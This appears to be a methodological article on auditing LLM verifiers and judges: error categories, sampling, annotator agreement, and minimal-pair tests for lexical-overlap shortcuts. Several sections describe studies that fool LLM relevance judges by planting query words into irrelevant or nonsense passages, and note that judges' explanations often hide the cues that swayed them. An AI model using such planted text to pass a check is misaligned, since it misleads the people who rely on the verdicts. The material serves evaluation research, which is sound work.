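A verifier may reject a correct candidate because the candidate's wording differs from the requirement's, because the verifier adds a condition that isn't in the requirement, or because it tends to find fault with any candidate. The false-rejection rate alone does not distinguish these causes.

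To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to change the words while keeping the meaning the same. Neither Jin and Chen nor Mahmud did this. Their studies also compare requirements in English with candidates in a programming language, so the wording always differs.

In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-Judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) took 332 correct programs that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and rewrote each one without changing what it did, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java programs and 36% of the Python ones. Some of this could be ordinary variation between answers, since every program had already been accepted once and any change in verdict had to be a rejection.

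*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of variable names and comments separately. Replacing variable names with random letters changed GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs by less than three percentage points in each of four languages. Inserting comments that misdescribed the program's task lowered acceptance by 22 to 27 points. These comments made GPT-4o reject more of the faulty programs too. GPT-4o apparently did not need familiar names to recognise correct code, but code still shows how each variable is used after it is renamed. In the BRAKE_MSG example, the name may be the only evidence of which message the engineers meant, so this result does not show that renaming is harmless there.

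Added demands are easier to see, because a reader can compare the model's explanation with the requirement. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting supposedly correct programs into 12 categories. The four largest were:

| Reason the model gave | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a rule that the requirement does not contain | 14.1% |
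| The program mishandles a boundary, such as using < for ≤ | 13.2% |
| The program conflicts with a misreading of the requirement | 11.7% |

Complaints about speed, style or numerical precision were rare. The largest category consists of broad claims that the algorithm is wrong, often without an input on which it would fail, so we can learn little about the cause from it. Farrag's results also suggest that some of these complaints were justified.

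Mahmud also found hardware reviews that added demands missing from the specification, such as a particular reset method or a limit on delay. Other rejections came from mistakes about Verilog. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier on the grounds that an operation would cut a number to four bits, but Verilog's rules extend it to eight. This mistake is neither a difference in wording nor an added demand, so the three causes do not cover every false rejection.

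An explanation written after the verdict may also fail to show why the model rejected a program. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the model could have been justifying an answer it had already given. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 cases, and in 93% of these GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation described as correct.

A general tendency to find fault should raise false rejections and lower false acceptances. Testing for it requires correct and faulty candidates and at least two prompts, which the 2026 study and Farrag's replication both had. GPT-4o's results closely fit the expected pattern. The longer prompt may encourage rejection, since the model has something to explain and repair only if it rejects the candidate. Farrag suggests that models may be accepting the request's premise that there is a defect to fix.

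Mahmud's main test used only one prompt, but comparing the models suggests that strictness alone doesn't explain why they rejected correct modules. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 both accepted 3.5% of the faulty modules, but GPT-5.4 rejected 16 times as many correct ones. If GPT-5.4 had only been stricter, it should also have accepted fewer faulty modules, so it probably understood the designs less well.

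### Why a fix for one error needs a test for the other

Changes that make a verifier more lenient often let more faulty candidates through. Mahmud asked the models to trace the circuit and write down their reasons before giving a verdict. GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 of 114 correct modules to 22, but its false acceptances rose from 2 of 114 faulty modules to 10. On this test, the change is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is less than about 5.6 times as bad as a false rejection (45 ÷ 8). If only 100 of 1,000 modules were faulty, the same rates would mean about 355 fewer false rejections and 7 more false acceptances, which would raise that limit to about 50 times. Some models improve without this trade-off. Gemma 4 31B's false rejections fell from 44 to 18, while its false acceptances stayed at four.

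When Niu and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reason step by step about automotive links, it caught 91% of the invalid links, up from 45%, but accepted only 75% of the valid ones, down from 83%. Its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 76.3%, while its macro-F1 rose from 58.8% to 63.7%, so whether the change looks like an improvement depends on which figure someone reports. The separate error rates for valid and invalid links show both effects.

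Running the code can reduce false rejections, but only for candidates that run. Jin and Chen built a filter that tests a rejected program alongside the model's proposed repair. It reverses the rejection if the two behave identically or if the repair fails where the original passes. The filter reduced GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2% and raised its false acceptances from zero to 1.8%. In Farrag's replication, it reduced false rejections from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised false acceptances from 0.8% to 1.2%.

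How much harm each error does depends on what happens after the verdict. *TraceLLM* (2026), which concerns the search for missing links, cites studies in which overlooking a true link is at least as harmful as accepting a false one, because engineers may then miss the effects of a change or leave a requirement untested. An engineer who reviews the proposed links can discard a wrong one but will never see a true link that the verifier rejected, so an audit has to include a sample of the verdicts of "no".

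## Collecting a verifier's mistakes and sorting them by cause

Two verifiers can make the same number of mistakes but need different fixes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 60 invalid trace links, one because the texts share a signal name, such as the ignition state, and the other because the candidate covers only half of the target content. Telling the model to ignore that signal might help the first verifier but not the second. Reinpold and colleagues counted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected links but did not sort them by cause. They suggested that identifying common types of error could lead to better verifiers, left this for future work, and published their results so that others could try.

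Error analysis means reading a verifier's wrong verdicts one by one and sorting them by cause. The steps are:

1. Write down what a candidate must contain to earn a yes.
2. Have two people label a sample separately, measure their agreement and settle the differences.
3. Run the verifier on the sample and collect wrong verdicts of both kinds.
4. Write a short note on each mistake, in free wording.
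5. Group the notes into categories and define each one.
6. Have a second person apply the definitions without seeing the first person's choices.
7. Count the mistakes in each category.
8. Recheck the labels where the verifier and the people disagree, and correct the counts.

### Agreeing on the right verdicts

The written criterion has to cover the cases that shared words make difficult. Several of the nine rules that Peng and colleagues gave their annotators do this. Annotators had to accept clear paraphrases, but answer no if an output discussed a related topic but left out a required qualifier, number or step. If a criterion had several mandatory conditions, an incidental mention of one was not enough, and a plan to do something did not count as having done it.

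Two groups then labelled all 2,458 items without seeing each other's labels or any model's verdicts, and agreed on 90.4%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.808, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%. Labels for trace links are less evenly split between accept and reject. Two people who each accept 90% of links would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, by chance, and the same 90.4% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.47.

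Peng and colleagues settled every disagreement by going back to the evidence. On coding sessions, one group's original labels scored 86.2% against the final ones, lower than GPT-5.4's 89.4%. An auditor with only that group's labels would have recorded some of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts as mistakes. The whole job took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per item. Many of the items were very long, so pairs of short requirements should take much less time.

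### Finding mistakes of both kinds

Which kind of mistake is more common depends on the model and the task. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that grade answers, 60–65% of errors were false acceptances. For the hardware reviewers that Mahmud tested, 85% of errors were false rejections. An auditor who reads only the more common kind of mistake can miss the causes of the other.

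Sampling the yes and no verdicts separately makes the rarer kind of mistake easier to find. The invented verifier from earlier made 60 false acceptances among 940 yes verdicts and 20 false rejections among 60 no verdicts. A random sample of 100 links would contain about six false acceptances and two false rejections. Reading all 60 no verdicts would find all 20 false rejections, but finding 20 false acceptances would require reading about 313 yes verdicts.

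The final count must correct for the uneven sampling. Each of the 20 sampled false acceptances represents three in the full set, while each false rejection represents one. If shared terms caused ten of the sampled false acceptances and none of the false rejections, they account for 30 of 80 mistakes, or 37.5%. Dividing ten by the 40 sampled mistakes would understate the share at 25%.

Running the verifier again on each mistake also helps, because some wrong verdicts are random. Mahmud asked GPT-5.4 for five verdicts on each of 228 modules, at a setting that lets answers vary. All five were wrong on 28 modules, and the verdicts were split on 16. The 28 are the better place to look for a cause. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers has limited value because it can't correct mistakes like these. Peng and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding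 criteria. On those, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of nine was never right.

### How many mistakes to read

If a cause accounts for a share *p* of all the mistakes, a random sample of *n* mistakes will miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, a sample of 14 has a 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, chance of missing a cause that accounts for 10% of all the mistakes. For a 95% chance of seeing a cause at least once, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

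| Share of mistakes with this cause | Mistakes to read for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |

By the same formula, even if every mistake in a random sample of 73 has the same cause, other causes could still account for about 4% of the verifier's mistakes, because the sample would miss them about 5% of the time (0.96⁷³ ≈ 0.05). Estimating how common a cause is takes more data than finding that it exists. If 20 of 100 sampled mistakes have a certain cause, its true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%.

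These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, which they often are not. Twenty wrong verdicts about BRAKE_MSG may all come from one oddly worded requirement, in which case reading more than one of them would add little. An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling mistakes from many requirements and documents, and by reporting how many different requirements each category covers.

### Turning notes into categories

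In a useful note, the reviewer describes the texts before guessing at a cause, for example, "Candidate watches IGN_STATUS and DOOR_MSG, never BRAKE_MSG. Accepted." Reviewers who start with free-form notes instead of a ready-made list are less likely to miss an unexpected kind of mistake.

Differently worded notes usually reduce to a few categories. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe the flaws in 3,000 explanations of whether a piece of code had a security hole. The models used 324 labels, of which 313 fitted eight categories. The researchers chose the eight categories beforehand, which made a good fit more likely, but the other 11 labels described only formatting slips or peculiarities of single functions.

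Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) published the most detailed scheme for sorting mistakes in trace links, in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*. They asked three models to link the documentation of two open-source projects, Crawl4AI and Unity Catalog, to the code it described, then read every false acceptance. The table gives the share of mistakes in each category, with the count in brackets.

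| Cause | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Crawl4AI (150) | GPT-4o, Crawl4AI (56) | o3-mini, Crawl4AI (38) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Unity Catalog (129) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption without evidence, often from a name | 61.3% | 98.2% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| Link to code that was not in the supplied set | 30.7% | 1.8% | 0% | 15.5% |
| Pattern from one part of the system applied to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 32.6% |
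| Link to internal details that the documentation does not cover | 8.0% | 0% | 47.4% | 0% |

The first category is the closest to the shared-term shortcut. For instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw the similar names of two classes, CosineStrategy and ChunkingStrategy, and assumed that one was built on the other. But the category also includes assumptions from general knowledge of software, so GPT-4o's 98.2% is not the share due to names alone. The totals also seem to combine five runs of the same test, in which case a mistake repeated in every run could count five times.

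Alor and colleagues compared the documentation behind the links a model found with the documentation behind those it missed. In Crawl4AI, the documentation named the code in 44.6% of the links that Claude 3.5 Sonnet found and 9.1% of those it missed. This fits the idea that models reject matches with different wording. However, 96% of the missed links were to whole classes, compared with 61% of the found links, which could also explain part of the difference. In Unity Catalog, the documentation nearly always named the code, and missed links were more common where it lacked a list of inputs and outputs.

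Peng and colleagues sorted verifier errors in rubric grading into two broad categories. In "partial satisfaction", the verifier accepts an answer that contains only fragments of what the criterion requires. One criterion required a table row to contain a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. In "requirement expansion", the verifier adds a requirement to the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that described a suitable software filter because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

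Some of their own examples fit neither category well. One criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English, replacing the criterion with a different rule. An auditor with only two categories might classify this as partial satisfaction and try to fix it by asking for complete evidence, which would probably not help.

Other schemes classify mistakes by their result and leave the cause open. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, the largest group of false acceptances, at 37%, is "uncaught wrong behavior", meaning that the model missed a bug. The groups for false rejections are more informative. In 33% of false rejections, the model complained about statements that were not in the code or about requirements that the code actually met, and in 19% it misunderstood the code.

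The working scheme below combines these categories with the mistakes described earlier.

| Category | How it shows in the texts | What would confirm it | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared term in another role | Both texts mention IGN_STATUS, but the candidate lacks BRAKE_MSG | Removing the shared term turns the yes into a no | Leaving the trigger condition out of the check |
| Partial coverage | The candidate contains some of the required parts | The verifier returns no when asked only about the missing part | A separate question for each part |
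| Guess from a name | The candidate's name suggests the right behaviour, but nothing else supports it | A neutral name changes the verdict | A definition of what the name refers to |
| Added demand | The candidate contains everything the requirement asks for | Adding the extra item turns the no into a yes | A rule that every no must cite the requirement |
| Untriggered condition | The circumstances for the requirement never arise | The verdict changes when "not applicable" is an option | That option, with a worked example |
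| Different wording | The candidate covers the target content under another name | Using the requirement's wording turns the no into a yes | A glossary or list of signals |
| Missing information | The answer depends on a document the verifier did not have | Supplying the document changes the verdict | Including the document |
| Wrong label or unclear requirement | Careful readers side with the verifier or disagree with each other | The requirement's author settles the question | A corrected label or a clearer requirement |

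Until someone has run the test in the third column, a category describes how a mistake looks and only suggests why it happened.

### Mistakes that fit several categories

A candidate that shares IGN_STATUS with the requirement and reports lost communication, but never checks for BRAKE_MSG, fits both of the first two rows. Forcing each mistake into one category can make the final ranking almost meaningless, as *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) found for wrong answers to mathematics problems. In that study, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for evidence of several kinds of failure in 12 models' answers. In one kind, called Compositional Collapse, the model noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it. In another, the model began correctly but later made an error that spread to later steps.

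Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 50.1% showed evidence of more than one kind of failure. A program assigned each answer to the first matching category on its list. Compositional Collapse was first on that list and was also the most common failure for all 12 models. When Beesetty moved the other category to the top, the most common failure changed for 11 of the 12. Across all possible orders, the share of Compositional Collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

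The simplest remedy is to record every category that applies to a mistake and let the percentages add up to more than 100. If a report needs one category per mistake, its author should state the order of the checks and repeat the count with other orders, which doesn't require rereading the mistakes.

### Rechecking the labels

A few bad labels can look like a major weakness in the verifier. The six hardware pairs that Mahmud removed for this reason had accounted for 59 of the 118 false acceptances across all 12 models. Most models had also seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source, but all of those apparent misses came from three of the six pairs.

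Beesetty traced another false pattern to translation errors. A problem asked what percentage of some puppies had spots, and the correct answer was 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese versions left out that 702 of the puppies were spotted, so the text supported 99 out of 900, or 11%. None of the 12 models gave the expected answer in either language. In the human review sample, Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers as Compositional Collapse, while native speakers gave that label to only 4 in one round and 8 in another. Beesetty noticed the errors because the gap between the model's labels and the native speakers' was much wider for this problem than for others.

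Mistakes that several models share are worth rechecking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined high-confidence errors by another type of judge model and found that language models often repeated them. One possible reason is that the criterion's text points to one answer and the human label gives another. On datasets with several human raters per item, the raters were unanimous on only 10 of 72 such errors.

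Rechecking labels only where the verifier disagrees with them favours the verifier, because each correction can remove a counted mistake but never add one. Rechecking a small random sample of the cases where they agree would give an estimate of how many wrong labels remain.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

A shortcut also produces correct verdicts. Suppose the candidate is "Report lost communication if IGN_STATUS or BRAKE_MSG is missing". A verifier that accepts it just because it mentions IGN_STATUS is right by luck, and will wrongly accept a candidate that omits BRAKE_MSG. When 90% of links are valid, most verdicts reached by the shortcut will be correct, so an auditor should read some of the correct verdicts too.

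Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 cases in which a model correctly reported that a hardware module was faulty. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each explanation with the real defect, and a third model settled their disagreements. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 named it in all 110 of its detections and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 113, though a perfect score on 113 cases is compatible with a true rate as low as 96.8%. Llama 3.3 70B detected 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of all faulty modules, so more than two-fifths of its detections lacked a correct explanation.

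The overall figure may be slightly too high. A person checked the 50 explanations the judges had marked as false claims and confirmed 48, but did not check all those marked as correct. Both judges also rated models from their own company more favourably, by up to nine points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case.

Hu and colleagues found much less difference between right and wrong verdicts in software security. They had six models fill in a structured record of how a program uses memory or other resources, then checked the records mostly with automated checks. The record contradicted itself or its verdict in 64% of correct verdicts and 59% of incorrect ones, and the other error rates were also nearly equal. Some of these errors may come from difficulty filling in a complicated form and need not have affected the verdict, but a correct verdict clearly did not indicate a correct record.

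In one of their examples, a program released a piece of memory and then used it again, a serious security flaw. The model reported the right type of flaw but put it in the wrong place, because a comment beside an earlier function call implied that the call released the memory. The function actually only removed an entry from an index. An engineer who followed the explanation would have repaired the wrong line.

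### Why a stated reason is weak evidence of the cause

An explanation that follows a verdict may only justify it, as with Jin and Chen's code reviews. In 15 of the hardware reviews, the explanation contradicted the verdict. For example, Gemma 4 31B approved a module and then explained that the module performed the wrong logical operation.

An explanation that agrees with the verdict is not much more reliable. If it mentions IGN_STATUS, the model may have accepted the link because of that term, or it may have accepted the link for another reason and then cited the term as an obvious similarity.

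Explanations are still useful for finding the relevant text. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), an auditor read 60 randomly chosen passages for each category that a model had assigned, and decided whether each assignment was valid from the passage and the category's definition alone. The auditor used the model's explanation only to locate the relevant words and, if the assignment was wrong, to classify the error. The paper acknowledges that reading the explanation could still influence the auditor. Reading it only after reaching a verdict would reduce that risk.

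### Letting a model sort the mistakes

Sorting hundreds of mistakes by hand is slow, so several studies have used another model to do it. Beesetty's results show that the model's reliability depends heavily on its instructions. Native speakers of 11 languages and Claude Sonnet 5 almost always agreed on whether a mathematical answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. On whether a wrong answer showed Compositional Collapse, their agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.093. The model assigned 66% of the wrong answers to that category, while the native speakers assigned 37%.

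To check whether the category was too vague for anyone to apply, Beesetty had a second set of native speakers judge the same answers. Where both people gave a definite judgment, their kappa was 0.659. Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions as the people, which included a narrower definition, an example and the option of answering "unclear". On the 106 answers that all of them had judged definitely, the model's kappa with the second set of people rose from 0.147 to 0.636, so the original prompt had caused most of the disagreement. However, the people and the model had all seen the same example, so their agreement may not extend to cases unlike it.

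Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), one model sorted errors in linear algebra and a second confirmed 82–83% of its choices. The second model saw each proposed category before deciding, which probably raised the figure. Models that judge separately can also agree for the wrong reason. With Beesetty's original instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.333 with Claude Sonnet 5 but no more than 0.09 with either set of people, so the two models partly shared an interpretation that the people rejected.

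Models also tend to report too many errors. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), models assigned error labels more readily than human experts did, and for many labels almost none of their assignments were correct on average. They did better with errors explicit in the text. The three models that Hu and colleagues asked to describe flaws disagreed widely on how common each type was. In the same 3,000 records, they reported 421, 874 and 2,972 unsupported assumptions, a category that includes guesses from names and comments.

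Planting known errors is one way to test a model before trusting its counts. Hu and colleagues inserted unsupported assumptions into records and asked models to find them. GPT-4.1 found 20% to 47% of them, depending on the type of security flaw. Mistral Large found at least 90%, but raised false alarms on up to 12% of records that had a different planted error. An auditor of trace links could plant invented pairs for each category, though planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

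### Repeating the analysis for each model

A list of causes for one verifier may not describe another, even if their scores are similar. Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. If overlap means shared mistakes divided by all the mistakes either model made, two models with 100 mistakes each would share about 28 on research reports and 34 on coding sessions. If each model were wrong on 10% of items, they would share about 10 by chance. Some items are therefore harder for every model, or have bad labels, but most mistakes are made by only one model in a pair.

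In Mahmud's results for hardware, Claude Haiku 5.5 made six mistakes and Gemini 3.1 Pro made seven. They shared two, so the same calculation gives an overlap of 2 in 11, or 18%. Three of the four mistakes that only Haiku made were false acceptances, while all five that only Gemini made were false rejections. The numbers are small, but an auditor who had studied only Gemini's mistakes would have expected a replacement to need protection against false rejections, whereas Haiku would mainly have needed protection against false acceptances.

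Like GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 made different mistakes on different types of text. It sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding sessions but judged facts and formatting in research reports strictly. When the model or the documents change, the labelled sample and written definitions remain useful, but the reading and counting have to start again.

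## Testing whether shared words cause the verdict

Reading a verifier's mistakes can suggest that shared words caused them. In *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis*, Etezadi and colleagues had GPT-4o list the requirements that planned changes to a satellite project would affect. The final lists contained 28 correct entries and 30 false acceptances. From reading the false acceptances, the researchers concluded that GPT-4o frequently relied on surface cues such as shared terminology, without determining whether a requirement depended on what was being changed. They did not report how many of the errors fit this pattern, and they left a closer investigation for later work.

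An example from the paper's introduction shows how this could happen. A planned change replaces or supplements SNMP, an older protocol for managing network devices, with a newer technology. Two requirements involve the system's internal use of SNMP, so the change affects them. A third mentions SNMP but concerns interoperability with other systems, and the change does not affect it. A verifier that matched on the term would list all three as affected. The paper uses the example only to explain the task, and GPT-4o may well have judged it correctly.

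A shared term in a false acceptance is weak evidence that the term caused the error, because correct rejections may share terms just as often. Suppose a reviewer finds a shared term in 24 of the 30 false acceptances (80%). If 80% of the requirements that GPT-4o correctly left out also share a term with the change, shared terms do not distinguish its mistakes from its correct rejections. Shared terms may well be this common among the satellite requirements. When Etezadi and colleagues tried a simple measure of similarity in meaning with a cut-off of 0.5, it selected 99% of the requirements for an average change.

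Texts that share words also tend to share a subject, and either the words or the subject could have misled the model. The model's explanation doesn't reliably show which one did. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), three open models only occasionally mentioned the irrelevant cues that had swayed their verdicts, and GPT-4o and two other closed models were even less transparent. Testing whether a word causes a mistake requires adding, removing or replacing it while leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

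### Planting search terms in irrelevant text

Search engine researchers have run this experiment. They use language models to label whether a passage answers a query, so the query serves as the requirement and the passage as the candidate.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models with human assessors on 4,222 passages retrieved for 129 queries. Labels ran from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for perfectly relevant, and a label of 2 or more counted as relevant. The assessors judged a third of the passages relevant. With a basic prompt that gave little more than the scale, GPT-4 judged 53% relevant and Command-R+ 84%, while GPT-4o was close to the assessors at 32%.

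Alaofi and colleagues read the disagreements and noticed that false acceptances often contained the query's words without answering it. GPT-4's false acceptances contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for its correct rejections and 74% for its correct acceptances. For all nine models, false acceptances contained more of the query's words than correct rejections did. But a passage with more of the query's words may also be closer to the query's subject, so the researchers planted query words in passages themselves.

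The experiment used two kinds of text. One was nonsense passages of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English, with a new passage for each of 53 queries. The other was real passages that both the assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant, 50 for each combination of model and prompt. Each text then received either the whole query at a random place or the query's words separately at scattered places. All the resulting passages should still have scored 0.

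With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query (about 14 of 53, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16% to 40%). It made this mistake less often when the query's words were scattered, and also with two longer prompts. Planting query words in real passages raised more of the scores above 0, but mostly only to 1, an intermediate score that still counts as irrelevant and that a yes-or-no verifier can't give.

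Another test suggests that the query's words mattered, not just the presence of an inserted sentence. When a nonsense passage began with a claim that it contained the exact answer, all the large models except Command-R+ still scored it 0. Planted query words also had little effect on GPT-4o's scores, especially in nonsense passages.

Agreement with human assessors only partly predicted resistance to planted text. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between Cohen's kappa and the average error on planted text was −0.678, so agreement accounts for about 46% of the variation in error. The basic prompt, for example, produced good agreement but more errors on planted text.

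Later experiments produced mixed results. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, planted queries and keywords at the start of random passages and scrambled words, and GPT-4o rated at most 1.0% of them highly relevant, against 2.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found much larger effects in some small open models. They took passages that both people and the model had labelled irrelevant and put one of three sentences at the start:

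| Inserted sentence | For the query "do goldfish grow" | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The query itself | The query, word for word | Gemma 3 4B gave most passages the top score; Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B were relatively robust |
| The query's words without an answer | A remark that presents "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping | Scores rose for some models, but Qwen 3 8B mostly stayed at 0 |
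| An answer without the query's words | A statement that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger | Most models gave a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3 |

Yu and colleagues interpret the last row as a failure to recognise relevance without shared words. That may be too harsh, because a 2 usually means that the passage contains some answer, but hidden among other material. An answer followed by an irrelevant passage fits that definition well.

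Passages that a search engine retrieved for a query are usually closer to its subject than random ones, which may explain why Yu and colleagues found more errors than Tamber and Lin. The two studies also used different models, but Alaofi and colleagues saw a similar contrast between real passages and nonsense within the same models. If closeness of subject is the reason, planted words should cause more errors in checking trace links, where even a bad candidate usually concerns the right part of the system.

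Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, offer evidence against the word-matching shortcut. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Wikipedia articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100 for a query but people had judged irrelevant. The model wrongly accepted about 70% of them. The probability it gave to "relevant" correlated only weakly with BM25, a standard score for word matching (0.26 on one set of queries and 0.28 on another). Because the articles had all ranked highly, their BM25 scores may have varied too little for a strong correlation to appear. Even so, shared words probably don't explain a large part of this model's false acceptances.

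None of these planting experiments used a leading model of 2026. GPT-4o's resistance suggests that current models would rarely accept nonsense text just because the query was pasted into it. Requirements where the right signal appears in the wrong role are a harder test.

### The HANS sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested small models for reliance on shared words, a shortcut they named the lexical-overlap heuristic. They generated the test sentences, known as HANS, from templates, which let them control what changed from one sentence to the next. In an example from *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), a model using the heuristic would conclude from "The judge and the president advised the scientist" that the scientist advised the judge.

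Training against the shortcut helps only partly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a procedure that finds such shortcuts and trains a model to avoid them. On HANS pairs where the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it, the procedure raised the score of BERT-base, a 2018 model, from 9.5% to 54.3%. That is little better than guessing, and the score varied widely between training runs.

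A model that always answered no would score 100% on those sentences, so the test also needs sentences with the same overlap that do follow. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) used equal numbers of both to test large language models on HANS. That balanced set still lacks pairs with little overlap, and without them an auditor cannot tell a model that relies on shared words from one that accepts nearly everything.

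### A test with four groups of pairs

An auditor can separate these possibilities by crossing high and low word overlap with fulfilled and unfulfilled requirements, using 100 pairs in each group. One measure of overlap is the share of the requirement's signal names and other content words that occur in the candidate. The auditor should fix the limits for "high" and "low" before running the verifier, and people who do not know the verdicts should decide which requirements are fulfilled. These results are invented:

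| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement fulfilled | 94 of 100 accepted | 82 of 100 accepted |
| Requirement not fulfilled | 27 of 100 accepted | 9 of 100 accepted |

The shortcut effect is the acceptance rate for unfulfilled pairs with high overlap minus the rate for unfulfilled pairs with low overlap. Here it is 27% − 9%, or 18 percentage points. A generally lenient verifier might accept 27% and 25%, for an effect of 2 points. A verifier that accepted every pair would have an effect of zero, so any report of the effect should include all four acceptance rates.

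For two separate groups of *n* pairs with acceptance rates *p* and *q*, the 95% range is approximately

(*p* − *q*) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*].

With *p* = 0.27, *q* = 0.09 and *n* = 100, the margin is 10.4 points, so the effect could be from 7.6 to 28.4 points. Detecting a smaller effect takes more data. If the rates were 14% and 9%, the margin would be 8.8 points and the range would include zero. Reducing the margin to 5 points at those rates would take about 310 pairs per group.

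In the top row, the verifier rejects 18 of the fulfilled pairs with low overlap but only 6 of those with high overlap, which suggests that it also rejects some candidates because they use different words.

The shortcut effect can also be used to estimate how many false acceptances the shortcut causes in practice. Suppose a project has 1,000 invalid links, of which 700 have high overlap. At the rates in the table, the verifier would accept 189 of the 700 and 27 of the other 300, 216 in total. If high overlap had no effect, the verifier would accept 9% of all 1,000, or 90. The shortcut would account for the other 126 false acceptances, or 58% of the total.

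This calculation assumes that overlap is the only relevant difference between the groups. That is unlikely if the auditor picks existing pairs, since candidates with more shared words may also be longer or closer to the requirement's subject. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) used a similar design to test medical verifiers, combining high and low overlap with passages from either the same clinical trial as an earlier report or an independent trial. Because the passages came unaltered from published reports, the paper does not claim that overlap caused any difference in the verdicts.

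### Changing one signal at a time

Minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect, are better evidence of a cause. The running example requires a fault code if BRAKE_MSG stops arriving while IGN_STATUS is RUN, and the target content is the missing BRAKE_MSG. The starting candidate is "Report lost communication if IGN_STATUS or BRAKE_MSG is missing", and its correct verdict is yes.

Replacing only BRAKE_MSG with DOOR_MSG removes the target content, so the verdict should change to no. Replacing only IGN_STATUS with WIPER_STATUS removes the shared trigger signal but keeps the target content, so the verdict should remain yes. With both signals replaced, the verdict should be no. The pattern across the four versions helps to identify what the verifier is doing:

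| What the verifier does | IGN_STATUS or BRAKE_MSG | WIPER_STATUS or BRAKE_MSG | IGN_STATUS or DOOR_MSG | WIPER_STATUS or DOOR_MSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the target content | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accepts any shared signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relies on the trigger signal | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Demands both signals | Yes | No | No | No |
| Accepts any report of lost communication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

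Comparing the last two columns is the key test for the shared-term shortcut. If the verifier accepts the candidate with IGN_STATUS and DOOR_MSG but rejects the one with WIPER_STATUS and DOOR_MSG, then IGN_STATUS made the difference. If it accepts both, the shared signal was unnecessary, and the similar subject is a likelier cause. An auditor who read only the first mistake could not tell these cases apart, because the shared term appears in it either way.

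A poor verifier can look reliable if tests check only whether irrelevant edits leave its verdict unchanged. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with both irrelevant edits and edits that should change the verdict. The models judged whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The models gave graded scores, and the researchers chose the cut-offs so that irrelevant edits would rarely change a verdict. At those cut-offs, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

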